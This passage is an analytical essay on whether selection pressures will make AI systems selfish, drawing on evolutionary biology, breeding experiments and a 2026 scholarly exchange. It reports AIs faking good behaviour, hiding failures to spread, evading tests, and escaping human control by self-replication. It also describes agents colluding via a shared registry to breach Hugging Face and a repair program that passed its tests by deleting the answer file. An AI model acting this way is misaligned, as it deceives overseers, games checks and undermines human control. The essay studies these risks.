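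This shows that an unconstrained agent can lose, but not that Hendrycks's agent would. The copies in the model must act before they know which action the environment will reward. An agent that followed the rule only when somebody was checking would be rewarded every time and would outgrow any fixed mixture.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a population that includes AIs that fake good behaviour. People penalise any AI they judge to be self-serving by restricting its copying. In the paper's numerical example, they misjudge 10% of cases. Helping people reduces an AI's growth by 10%, faking help reduces it by 15%, and escaping human control reduces it by 20%. Under these assumptions, honest helpers grow fastest only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of an offender's copies. Openly self-serving AIs grow fastest if the penalty is lighter.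 If it is heavier, the fakers do, because they avoid it altogether while honest helpers are sometimes penalised by mistake.

The numbers in this model are invented, but the argument depends on whether faking good behaviour slows an AI's growth less than behaving well does. If it does, no penalty makes honest AIs grow fastest, and the "don't get caught" agent has the advantage. Whether it does depends on how well people can check AIs' behaviour, which Hendrycks's paper does not estimate.

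### Why altruism may not extend to humans

Natural selection has also produced animals that help each other. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for companions that have failed to feed, and sterile worker ants spend their lives serving their colony. Hendrycks reviews the main mechanisms proposed to explain such behaviour and argues that none of them would protect people from AI.

**Kin selection.** According to a rule named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, selection favours helping a relative if

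$$rb > c$$

where $c$ is what the help costs the helper in offspring, $b$ is what the recipient gains, and $r$ is their relatedness. Giving up one offspring so that a full sibling can have three more is worthwhile, because $r$ is one half and $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$. Hendrycks states the rule the wrong way round, but his argument survives the correction. An AI and a person share almost none of the information that the AI passes on, so $r$ is close to zero, and even a huge benefit to the person would not repay a small cost to the AI. Two copies of the same model are nearly identical, so kin selection could make AIs favour each other over people.

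The first half of this argument is sound. Hendrycks adds that people are more closely related to cows than to AIs and still treat cows badly, but this comparison is irrelevant because $r$ measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the trait in question, not overall similarity. This definition also limits the second half of the argument. Copies of one model gain by helping each other when they compete with different models, but if every agent runs the same model, helping another copy does not change any model's share of the population.

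AI agents have already worked together against their developers' wishes. Brennan and colleagues describe a test at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, in which roughly 1,200 agents were each given a cybersecurity task to do in isolation. The agents turned a shared software registry into a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then helped break into Hugging Face's systems. Investigators found that some agents helped others at no benefit to themselves, as kin selection would predict, but that others refused to take part. Brennan and colleagues caution that the episode does not show how the agents acquired these habits. Training on human text, for instance, could teach cooperation without any selection among AI lineages.

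**Reciprocity.** Animals and people also help those who will help them in return, or help in order to gain a good reputation. Hendrycks accepts that this could work between people and AI as long as people have something to offer. Once AIs are far more capable, he expects them to have as little reason to cooperate with us as we have to cooperate with ravens.

Lo and Zhao calculate when reciprocity would stop working. In their model, a failure occasionally hits every copy of a model line at once, and people choose which copies to restore. Helping people slows a copy's growth in normal times but improves its chance of being restored. A line therefore grows fastest if some of its copies help, as insurance. If people always restore the right copies and the AIs cannot restore themselves, the share of helpers that maximises the line's growth is $p/c$, where $p$ is the probability of a failure in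 each generation and $c$ is the fraction by which helping reduces growth. With $p = 2\%$ and $c = 10\%$, that share is a fifth.

That share falls to zero if people's rescue decisions are less than about 86% accurate. Even with perfect accuracy, it falls to zero once the AIs' own ability to recover reaches about a fifth of what people can provide. Reciprocity could therefore fail long before AIs stop needing people, a more pessimistic result than Hendrycks's.

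In the model, people can also stop selection from favouring selfish AIs if they reward helpful AIs in normal times as well as rescuing them. Selection favours AIs that always help if $rB \geq c$, where $B$ is the reward as a fraction of normal growth and $r$ now measures how accurately people direct it. This condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with good judgement in place of kinship. If people are right 90% of the time, $r$ is 0.8, and a reward of 12.5% is enough when $c$ is 10%.

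However, somebody has to judge the AIs, and people who do not may share the benefits. Lo and Zhao find that if everyone benefits equally, the people who judge carefully eventually die out. The free-rider problem is more plausible than the mechanism behind this result, which assumes that people inherit the habit of checking AIs and have fewer descendants because of it. That is a poor description of how companies and governments decide what to test.

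**Group selection.** A trait that harms individuals can spread if it helps their group outcompete others. Hendrycks replies that a mixed group of humans and AIs would lose to a group of only AIs unless the humans contributed something. He adds that loyalty within groups often goes with hostility between them, as in chimpanzees, which cooperate within their troop and attack others.

The argument assumes that the most productive group wins. In Rainey's experiment with red and green bacteria, the slower strain survived because the experimenters discarded communities that lost either strain. If customers refused to deal with companies run entirely by AI, companies that mix humans and AI could likewise outlast more efficient ones. This protection would last only while those customers controlled something the companies needed.

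**Moral reasoning.** More intelligent AIs might discover better moral principles, as the philosopher Peter Singer thinks people did when they extended their concern from their families to strangers. Hendrycks argues that relying on this requires confidence in three claims: that reason can discover moral truths, that people would be better off if AIs applied them, and that AIs that know them will act on them. If each claim independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be only about 51%. The second claim is doubtful even for familiar moral theories. An AI maximising total pleasure might replace people with digital minds that need less space and energy. One that followed Immanuel Kant's ethics would not kill or deceive people, but might not care whether they flourished.

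This is a good reason not to stake humanity's future on moral progress. It is a weaker reason to expect selfish AI, since an AI could learn ordinary decency from human writing and training without discovering any moral truths. Whether decent AIs would spread depends on whether their decency attracts more users than it drives away.

Hendrycks is more hopeful about well-designed incentives, an artificial conscience that blocks harmful actions, and an "AI Leviathan" (a coalition of AIs that would restrain selfish ones).

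### What a critic has to show

Hendrycks says that anyone who calls natural selection negligible must argue that it will not happen or that it will be weak. To argue that it will be weak, they must show that AIs will adapt slowly, that there will be few different ones, and that they will face little competition.

That requirement is too strict, because a critic does not need all three. Even fierce competition between companies cannot produce selection if there is no variation. A modest advantage also has little effect over only a few rounds of selection, however many variants there are.

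Hendrycks expects AI generations to become so short that millions could pass in a human lifetime. Lo and Zhao estimate that one cycle of training and release now takes three months to a year. In the earlier example, model B, which hides its failures, came to dominate in ten rounds, which would take two and a half to ten years at that rate. With a 1% advantage, it would need 180 rounds, or 45 to 180 years. These times apply to traits that spread only when developers train new models. Selection among finished models can be much faster, since customers can switch within days and companies can start new copies in seconds.

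A critic can also accept that selection will be strong but deny that it will favour selfishness. In *Will humanity be subjugated by superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry argues that even a highly competitive race is unlikely to make AIs selfish, and compares AIs to domesticated dogs. If selfish AIs lose customers, more intense competition will make them rarer more quickly. Hendrycks describes the danger from selection as "a question of degree", but how strong selection is does not determine which traits it favours.

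### From "selected" to "selfish"

In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry agrees that Darwinian selection reliably produces selfish and aggressive creatures, in computers as well as in nature. But Boudry and Friederich dispute that the selection now acting on AI will give it an evolved animal's drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a similar case. Organisms evolved to seize resources and keep others away because they had to compete for them, whereas people select AI for being useful, which on this account makes it submissive and flattering, "the opposite of selfish".

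Part of this disagreement is about what "selfish" means. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* also warns that flattering chatbots may confirm people's unrealistic beliefs and make them more extreme. If flattery helps a chatbot spread while harming its users, the chatbot is selfish by Hendrycks's definition, even if it is submissive.

Hendrycks also expects selection to favour AIs that are hard to switch off. A company with two equally good systems will probably keep the one it has built into its daily operations. An AI with more influence and resources can also achieve more for its owner, who then has a reason to keep it and give it more. His critics see no reason why selection for usefulness would produce a desire for control. Both could be right, because a system can become hard to remove without wanting anything.

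Unselfish motives can also have selfish evolutionary effects. Parents who care for their children spread their own genes, which is selfish in Hendrycks's sense, but many of them love their children for the children's sake. Similarly, an AI that really cared about its users might spread because it cared. Hendrycks answers that AIs may one day be able to edit their own values, and that those that value anything above their own spread will then lose to those that don't. An AI that cared about people could still put growth first while it had competitors and help people later, but only if the competition eventually eased.

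## Whether it matters who does the selecting

Many of Hendrycks's examples of selfishness come from animals that humans did not breed, whereas engineers, managers and customers choose which AI systems to copy. Boudry and Friederich think this difference undermines his conclusion. Their dispute goes back to Darwin, who introduced natural selection by comparing it with selective breeding by humans.

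Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with farm animals and garden plants because his readers already knew what breeders could do. Boudry and Friederich recount that he then used an intermediate case to move from selection by breeders to selection by nature.

- In methodical selection, a breeder has a result in mind and picks the parents most likely to produce it.
- In unconscious selection, people breed from the animals they like best without intending to change the breed. Darwin's example was a man who simply wants good pointers and so breeds from his best dogs. After many owners have done this for generations, pointers have changed, though nobody planned it.
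- In natural selection, nobody chooses. Some individuals survive and reproduce better than others in their surroundings.

The Price equation applies unchanged to all three, and some philosophers classify breeding as natural selection. *The causes of COVID-19* quotes Gustavo Caponi, who follows Robert Brandon in calling artificial selection a type of natural selection. Some computer scientists distinguish the two. *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reserves "natural selection" for programs that copy themselves and cease to exist if they fail to meet the conditions for survival. It classes evolutionary algorithms as artificial selection because an external procedure determines which candidates live and reproduce.

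Either usage is harmless if used consistently throughout an argument. "Blind selection" is a clearer name for cases where no agent with foresight chooses what to copy.

### Hendrycks's reasons for dropping the distinction

In an appendix to his paper, Hendrycks explains why he does not separate natural from artificial selection. He cites Godfrey-Smith's remark that artificial selection "is not of theoretical importance within biology itself", but he relies mainly on the premise that competition keeps people from choosing the AIs they would ideally want. If competition determines the choice, he sees little point in calling the selection artificial. On this view, nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection.

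He adds that breeding against selfishness could fail even if people tried it. Other developers might build more selfish agents that spread faster. People might also come to depend on an agent before they discover what is wrong with it, much as it is now too late to shut down the internet and design a more secure one.

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" between two of his premises. His first premise, that natural selection acts on AI, is argued from the Lewontin conditions and uses a broad meaning that includes breeding. His second, that natural selection favours selfishness, is plausible for blind selection but not for breeding, since people have bred many kinds of dog to be meek and obedient, and have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing. If "natural selection" includes breeding in both premises, the second is doubtful, and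 if it means only blind selection, the Lewontin conditions are not enough to establish the first.

The accusation is fair to this short form of the argument, but the appendix contains a way to repair the argument. If competition forces people to copy whatever spreads best, human choice might make no difference to the outcome. This repair works only where competition rewards selfishness. For example, the commercial pressure on a dog breeder who has to sell puppies to families makes gentle dogs more common.

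### Darwinian spaces

Boudry and Friederich support their case with a framework from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. He treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree and places populations in an abstract space whose dimensions are features that can vary. Paradigm cases, such as most animal populations, cluster in one region. Marginal cases satisfy some of the requirements weakly. Empires, for example, can grow at different rates without clearly reproducing, and most computer viruses reproduce without varying.

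The dimensions include how faithfully offspring copy their parents, how much variation there is, whether only specialised cells, such as eggs and sperm, pass traits on, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck or location. Another is the smoothness of the "fitness landscape". On a smooth landscape, a small change in design makes a small change in success, so a population can improve step by step, whereas on a rugged one nearly every small change is disastrous.

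AI development lies some distance from the paradigm on several of these dimensions.

| Dimension | Paradigm case | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | High but imperfect; in complex cells, at most about one mutation per ten billion DNA base pairs per generation | Almost perfect when someone copies weights, much looser when someone trains a successor |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Small adjustments and complete redesigns |
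| Route of inheritance | From parents to offspring | Also between competitors and unrelated models |
| Foresight | None | Engineers predict some effects of a change and choose among the results |

Boudry and Friederich consider foresight the most important of these. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had already used Godfrey-Smith's framework to describe what he called the "de-Darwinizing" of culture, in which customs that people design gradually replace ones they copied without reflection. Foresight can enter AI development when engineers decide which variants to make and when people decide which to keep. Boudry and Friederich give more weight to the second decision, because a breeder who always keeps the gentlest animals will get gentler animals even if all the variation is random.

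The framework gives a good reason to distrust simple analogies between AI and wild animals. It is less useful for judging whether AI will be harmful, because a population's distance from the paradigm does not determine its traits. For example, engineers who design weapons with great foresight and copy only the deadliest are about as far from blind selection as possible, but the weapons they produce are still deadly.

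### Control of reproduction

Boudry and Friederich judge whether a population is domesticated by who controls its reproduction. Dairy cattle are domesticated because farmers decide which of them breed. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Animals that escape and regain control of their reproduction have gone feral. By this test, current AI is domesticated, because people decide which models to develop, release and withdraw. GPT-5, for example, did not emerge from competition among slightly different copies that GPT-4 had made of itself.

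Boudry and Friederich stress that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". People have bred some dogs for aggression, and an army could breed AI systems for lethality while keeping full control of their reproduction.

Selection could still involve foresight if humans lost control of AI. Advanced AI systems might control their own reproduction and plan which successors to build. Boudry and Friederich see no reason to expect such selection to be any blinder than selective breeding by humans. But the AIs would be selecting for their own purposes, so people would have no particular reason to find their foresight reassuring.

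People can also control reproduction completely and still fail to notice a trait they are spreading. Two long breeding programmes show how much the results depend on what the breeder measures.

### Foxes bred for tameness

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness to study how wild animals become domestic. Experimenters observed how each fox reacted to human contact, such as a gloved hand. Most were fearful, aggressive or both. According to *Human Social Evolution*, the experimenters bred from about the tamest 10% of each generation, and within several generations the foxes were seeking human contact.

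Selection this strict can change a population quickly. If tameness follows a bell curve, the top 10% are on average about 1.75 standard deviations tamer than the population. If their offspring retain a third of that advantage, average tameness rises by more than half a standard deviation in one generation.

The experimenters also bred a separate strain for aggression. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL* reports that after more than 40 generations apart, the tame foxes are eager for human contact, the aggressive ones are difficult to handle, and the difference is genetic. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* summarises a smaller comparison of 12 to 19 foxes descended from a tame line with nine or ten ordinary Finnish farm foxes. The tame foxes took food from a person's hand more readily and had less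 of the stress hormone cortisol in their blood. Crosses between the two groups fell between them.

The experiment became famous because, as the foxes grew tamer, some also developed floppy ears, curly tails, shorter snouts and patches of colour, although nobody had selected for these traits. Many scientists took this as evidence of a "domestication syndrome", a set of physical changes that accompanies tameness in many species. In 2019 the biologist Kathryn Lord and colleagues objected that this account left out the foxes' earlier history. Belyaev's foxes came from fur farms and had ancestors on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where, as *Fear and Foxes* notes, farmers had valued beautiful fur and the ability to breed in captivity. The founding population had already spent about 50 years in captivity.

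Later measurements support part of this objection. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* found a larger difference in skull shape between wild and farmed foxes than between unselected farmed foxes and the tame strain, though its samples were small. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* adds that the strain bred for aggression also has some of the supposed signs of domestication, so selection for tameness cannot be their only cause. The paper cites an earlier distinction between the farmers' conscious selection for fur and unconscious selection for animals that would reproduce in cages.

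Lord's critique weakens the claim that tameness brings a standard set of physical changes. It does not undermine the evidence that selection changed behaviour, since the tame and aggressive strains came from similar farm stock and diverged under opposite breeding rules. Breeders who can see a trait, score it and control which animals mate can therefore move it in either direction. The critique also means Belyaev did not show how fast anyone could tame a wild population, because the fur farmers had already made the animals somewhat tamer without intending to.

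### Hens bred for eggs

Egg producers wanted hens that laid well, and commercial breeders measured laying accurately. The producers had not asked for aggressive hens, but some highly productive lines pecked their cage mates far more than others did, sometimes to death.

In 1982 the animal geneticist William Muir started an experiment to breed hens better suited to shared cages. He housed the daughters of each cock together and kept or rejected each family as a whole, based on how the group had done, so no one had to identify the aggressive hens (Muir 1996, *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*). Between the second and sixth generations, annual mortality in the shared cages fell from 68% to 8.8%. By the end, hens in shared cages were no more likely to die than hens living alone. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (Muir, Cheng and Croney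 2014) reports that the number of eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237, largely because more hens survived.

*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Craig and Muir, 1996) compared the group-selected line with an unselected control and a commercial line from the same original stock. Breeders had continued to select the commercial line for about 20 years, based on the productivity of hens in single-bird cages. Each line was housed in 48 sets of single cages and 48 twelve-hen cages, and all the hens had intact beaks. When hens lived alone, the commercial line laid the most eggs. In twelve-hen cages, the group-selected line laid the most because death rates differed between the lines.

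| Line | How breeders chose the parents | Dead by 58 weeks of age in twelve-hen cages |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Productivity in single-hen cages | 89% |
| Control | No selection | 54% |
| Group-selected | Performance of family groups | 20% |

A hen in a single cage has nobody to peck, so aggression cannot have raised her score there by harming rivals. In Sober's terms, there was selection for laying and selection of aggression, because the two went together in these birds. The geneticist Bruce Griffing had worked out the general case in the 1960s. Let $D$ be a hen's effect on her own egg count and $S$ her effect on the count of each cage-mate. In a cage of $n$ hens, her total effect is

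$$T = D + (n-1)S$$

Suppose an aggressive hen lays 20 more eggs a year than a calm one but reduces each cage-mate's output by 5. In a cage of nine, she changes the yearly total by $20 + 8 \times (-5) = -20$ eggs. A breeder who tests hens singly measures only $D$, her 20 extra eggs, and keeps her, while one who compares whole cages measures $T$, the net loss of 20, and rejects her family. With these numbers, testing hens singly favors a hen who lowers the cage's total whenever the cage holds more than five.

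The commercial line was not a randomly assigned arm of Muir's experiment, and two decades of commercial breeding may have changed it in other ways. Muir and colleagues describe a cleaner comparison, in which breeders used the same procedure to select individual Japanese quail for weight in two populations, both kept in cages of sixteen. The populations differed only in whether cage-mates were half-siblings or a random mixture. Weight increased about ten times as much among the half-siblings, and 6.6% of them died from fighting and cannibalism, against 8.5% in the random cages. A quail that bullied its relatives harmed birds that shared its genes, so individual selection favoured bullying less.

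Breeding for production doesn't always make animals more aggressive. *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production* describes hens that became less aggressive when bred for efficient use of feed, and others that became more aggressive when bred for egg production. The side effect depends on which traits are correlated in a particular population, so it has to be measured there.

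Boudry and Friederich warn that domesticated animals may be dangerous, but their warning is mostly about animals bred for aggression. The hen breeders controlled every mating and still got aggression they did not want. This supports Hendrycks's complaint that selecting AI agents one at a time misses how they will behave among other agents. A developer who scores an agent working alone, like a breeder who keeps hens in single cages, does not observe how it treats others.

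But the hens also show that a human selector can notice a problem and change the rule, which blind selection can't do. Once Muir judged families by how they did together, mortality fell by almost 60 percentage points in four generations. The egg industry also had a reason to care, since dead hens cost it money. Even so, producers commonly trimmed beaks and dimmed the lights, which reduced the damage without removing the tendency to peck. Breeders have less reason to correct a trait when it harms somebody else.

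Software can go wrong in the same way. *The artificial life lesson* (adaptivesoftware, 2026) describes GenProg, a program that repairs faulty code by making random changes and keeping the versions that pass the most tests. When used to repair a sorting program, it produced one that returned an empty list, because the test checked only whether anything was out of order. In another case, the test compared a program's output with a file containing the right answer, and the winning program deleted the file. In both cases, people had set the rule for selection and controlled every copy.

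### The exchange over evolvable AI

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels wrote about "evolvable AI" in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. They use the term for AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. The abstract, which The Living Library reprints, describes two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for fitness and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes.

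The two terms closely match Boudry and Friederich's contrast between domesticated and feral AI, so the two sides agree that the difference matters. They disagree about how reassuring the breeder scenario is and how long it will last. Boudry replied in a letter to the journal and in online essays, and the three researchers published a response in July.

**Breeding for intelligence.** *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, illustrates the main objection to comparing AI with farm animals. Farmers selected for traits such as milk yield and size, which did not help animals escape human control. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which is largely why people can control other species. Selection could therefore weaken the advantage that keeps people in control.

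In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry argues that greater ability does not bring a wish to dominate. Programmers have spent decades selecting chess programs for playing strength, and those that can beat any grandmaster are no harder to switch off than weak ones. In his view, a drive for self-preservation has to either be programmed directly or arise over thousands of generations of blind selection.

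Chess programs are good evidence that skill alone does not produce ambition, but weak evidence about control, because they can only choose moves. An AI agent that writes software and runs commands has the means to get around its overseers if it had a reason to. Boudry's list of where such a reason could come from also leaves out ordinary training. As Mallen and Shlegeris argue, reinforcement learning could strengthen motives that nobody programmed, and this could happen in a single model, without many generations of selection.

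The objection also has a weakness, since breeders have often selected for controllability directly. Belyaev did so with foxes, and the centre acknowledges that thousands of years of breeding have made domestic species more controllable. AI developers can also select for both ability and obedience. But if the two conflict, as laying well alone and living peacefully with others did in the commercial hens, a developer who keeps the most capable model will tend to keep a less controllable one, unless controllability counts for enough in the test.

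Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also object that the comparison with breeding assumes central control. They think the selection of AI systems is closer to ecology than to farming. Anyone can download an open-weight model, alter it and pass it on. Even if its developer selected for docility, platforms may select versions that hold users' attention, and criminals may select versions that evade filters.

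Boudry replies that selection by many uncoordinated people is still breeding. Medieval farmers had no central programme for wheat or dogs either, and their varied preferences produced many different breeds. By the same reasoning, having many selectors should make it less likely that all AI converges on one selfish type. If a criminal breeds an AI for fraud, the fraud comes from the criminal's intentions, just as addictive cigarettes came from tobacco companies' wish for profit.

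He is right that none of this is strictly blind selection. Much of it is Darwin's intermediate case, unconscious selection, in which each person chooses for private reasons and nobody chooses the overall result. A variety of selectors helps only if their preferences vary. If thousands of users with otherwise different tastes all abandon slow agents, they will favour whatever makes agents fast, including skipped safety checks that none of them knows about. One dangerous breed is enough to cause harm if it spreads widely, even if the other breeds do not converge with it.

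The two sides also disagree about how to describe the result. Müller and colleagues ask who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis for a stronger drug. Boudry and Friederich had anticipated this with the example of cocker spaniels. One could say that the spaniels' genes manipulate people by producing floppy ears, but they consider this description empty because the owners' taste for floppy ears already explains everything. That seems right for spaniels but less clearly so for an addictive product, where what people choose differs from what they would want on reflection. Knowing only that somebody chose the product doesn't explain why it harms them.

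**Judging by outward behaviour.** Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) emphasise in *Reply to Boudry* that people will have to judge complex AI systems "phenotypically", by what they do rather than how they work inside. Such tests can easily miss rare but catastrophic failures. Suppose a model fails disastrously once in 100,000 uses. Ten thousand independent tests have only about a 10% chance of revealing the fault, but a million uses will produce about ten disasters.

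Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, grants that this is probably true and carries some risk, but replies that breeders have always worked this way. They selected dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. Darwin made the same observation in 1859, writing that breeders can act only on visible traits, while nature can act on every internal organ. Boudry and Friederich concede that breeding this way sometimes went wrong, as when potato breeders accidentally revived a dormant gene and produced poisonous varieties.

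Domestication shows that people can breed useful organisms without understanding them. But a fault in a model's weights is present in every copy, so it can harm more people than a dog with a hidden fault can. An advanced AI may also recognise a test and work out what the testers want, which a crop plant cannot do.

Boudry and Friederich find that possibility partly circular as an explanation. An AI that hides its selfishness to survive selection must already be selfish, so the hiding cannot explain where the selfishness came from. For a Darwinian explanation, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it. It is fair to ask anyone who says that natural selection creates scheming AI to show how this could happen. But the objection offers little reassurance to someone worried about the outcome, and Müller and colleagues say that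 their concern applies whether deception evolves or emerges from training.

Boudry doubts that current language models deceive in the biological sense. A moth whose wings resemble an owl's eyes has no intentions, but the genes for those wings spread because the wings fool predators. By contrast, he argues, a deployed language model's future spread does not depend on whether it deceives anyone. He thinks its apparent lies imitate human writing, as a chatbot's declaration of love does. When developers notice deceptive behaviour, they train the next version against it, which makes deception a disadvantage.

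But in some markets, a model's spread can depend on deception. Model B spread by hiding its failures, and like the moth, it needed no wish to mislead. Retraining, like testing before release, works only against deception that developers detect.

In their rejoinder, the three researchers argue that when some experts fear the collapse of society, policy should address the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry thinks such a precautionary rule ignores the harm of forgoing a technology, and blames it for the bans on Golden Rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. He allows an exception for catastrophic and irreversible risks, so this part of the dispute depends on whether evolving AI poses such a risk.

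### A program that breeds programs

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think some current techniques are moving towards the ecosystem scenario. Their most striking example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues described in 2025. It keeps an archive of coding agents, programs that use a language model to write and repair software. In each round it selects an agent from the archive and has a language model create a modified version. It then tests the new agent on coding problems to see whether it works and does something interestingly new. Because the agents are themselves made of code, an improvement in their coding skill can also make the system better at producing further improvements.

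Boudry classifies this as breeding. Human designers chose the two sets of coding problems, SWE-bench and Polyglot, and an agent's scores on them largely determine whether it has offspring. None of the agents copies itself outside the experiment or competes by any other standard.

Tierra, an older system that both sides discuss, makes the contrast clearer. It is a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Its designer set them no task, and the programs that became common were those that got themselves copied. These came to include parasites that exploited other programs, and others that exploited the parasites. People could stop all reproduction by turning off the computer, but they did not choose which programs reproduced.

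The Darwin Gödel Machine is much closer to a farm than to Tierra if the test is who chooses the parents. It is a hard case because people do only part of a breeder's work. They set the standard and can stop the process, while software makes the variants, scores them and picks the next parents. A farmer who looks over every litter may notice a vicious puppy even when breeding for coat colour, but an automatic test detects only what its designers thought to measure, as GenProg's empty list illustrates.

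Such a system would become less like a farm if its agents' reproduction depended less on their scores and more on their own success in the world. Suppose each agent had to earn money online to pay for its computing time, and the agents with the most money made the most modified copies of themselves. People might have set up this system, but they would no longer decide which behaviour it rewarded. Fraud would raise an agent's fitness whenever it was profitable.

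### When AI goes feral

AI models have already copied themselves in tests. Müller and colleagues cite this as a sign that the ecosystem scenario is getting closer, but say the copying is "not yet a consequence of evolution". Copying alone only makes a population larger, because selection can't act on copies that are identical. Digital copying is so accurate that random errors would supply little useful variation, so the differences would probably have to come from deliberate changes by people or by the AI itself.

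*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) lists five properties to check for when assessing whether an AI system could "become a lineage".

- It can start new copies of itself without human help.
- Features such as prompts, memories, tools or adjusted weights persist from one copy to the next.
- Something produces variation, such as fine-tuning or self-modification.
- Some variants do better than others, for example by scoring well, attracting users or avoiding removal.
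- It has access to the outside world, through web browsers, cloud computers or robots, for instance.

A system can meet some of the Lewontin conditions and still not evolve by natural selection. Rana and Singh mention an agent that rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory while it works. It varies and keeps what it has learned, but a single agent is not a population. If it also started copies that kept their own changes, and some of those copies obtained more computing power than others, all the conditions would be met.

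Both sides agree that AI that reproduced and evolved in this way outside human control would be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion that, in that case, AI systems could come to seek dominance and resist being switched off after many generations of competing for computing power and money. Boudry supports the three researchers' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. He also thinks it plausible that some will eventually get loose, by accident or because somebody releases them, and accepts that incomplete attempts to eradicate them would favour the ones hardest to remove.

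Boudry disagrees about how close this is and how bad it would be. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment", after the city where COVID-19 was first detected. Boudry objects that the virus came from a lineage with an immensely long history of selection in wild animals, while AI has always been domesticated. The rejoinder answers that the point of the comparison was that people knew how new animal diseases could reach humans and could have regulated those routes more strictly beforehand.

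Boudry's point about ancestry suggests that newly feral AI would start out with different traits from a wild predator's. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay observed that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they descend from animals that people bred. AI that escaped after years of selection for helpfulness might likewise keep some of its old habits, but only until selection removed them, and a model that rewrites its own copies could change much faster than dogs do.

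If AI did go feral, Boudry expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AIs hunting down the escaped ones. He points out that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely eat all their prey. The Hungarian centre is less hopeful in its account of the April paper. It notes that the rabies virus manipulates mammals without intelligence, and argues that an efficient self-replicating AI would eventually divert resources that people need to survive.

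The comparison with parasites depends on the AI continuing to need people. A parasite that kills every host dies with them, and an AI is in much the same position if people power and repair its computers. An AI that could maintain its own machines would be a competitor, and competitors do drive each other extinct. Boudry mentions the large mammals that prehistoric humans wiped out, but considers them an exception because an unusually intelligent species was hunting much less intelligent ones. He expects feral AI to face well-behaved AIs that are just as capable. That defence works only if the well-behaved AIs remain capable and obedient, which depends on the people who select them.

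## Firms as selectors and as the things selected

Most of the people who select AI systems work for firms. A company such as OpenAI trains many candidate models, tests them, and chooses which to release and which to build on. Customers, investors and courts determine which companies last. If a company shrinks or goes bankrupt, its managers could have little influence on future AI, even if they chose models as carefully as Muir chose hens.

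The Price equation can separate selection by firms from selection among firms. Suppose a careful firm and a careless firm each run 100 AI systems, and the trait is the share of a firm's systems that refuse to take dangerous shortcuts. The careful firm then replaces some of its systems, which raises this share but drives away customers.

| Firm | Systems now | Share that refuse | Systems next round | Share that refuse |
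|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 100 | 60% | 90 | 90% |
| Careless | 100 | 40% | 110 | 40% |
| Both | 200 | 50% | 200 | 62.5% |

The selection term, which comes from the careless firm's faster growth, is −1 percentage point. The transmission term, which comes from the careful firm's own choices, is +13.5 points. In this round, the managers' choices change the overall share far more than the market does. But if the careful firm keeps losing a tenth of its systems every round while the careless one gains a tenth, and neither changes its models again, the share falls back below 50% by the seventh round. If the careful firm had lost no customers through its caution, the share would have stayed at 65%.

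How much a firm's intentions matter therefore depends on how strongly markets select among firms, which economists have debated since 1950.

### Profit without foresight

Economists in 1950 usually assumed that firms choose whatever maximises their profit. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) objected that this gives managers no guidance when the future is uncertain, because the plan with the higher average profit may also carry a greater risk of ruin. He proposed starting from results instead, since profitable firms survive and loss-making ones disappear, whatever their managers were thinking.

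He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer might think they chose wisely. If somebody moves the petrol to another road, the travellers on that road will be the ones who keep going, although nobody has changed route. Similarly, an economist can predict that higher wages will lead an industry to use fewer workers per machine, even if every manager says that wages make no difference to hiring. Firms that already use fewer workers per machine will have lower costs, and more of them will survive.

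Long survival does not prove skill either. Alchian borrowed a calculation from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the two players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. The leading AI companies are few and mostly young, so their success so far is weak evidence that markets reward their policies.

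Alchian allowed that people plan, but he thought managers mostly copy successful firms and sometimes innovate by copying them imperfectly. In his analogy, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection.

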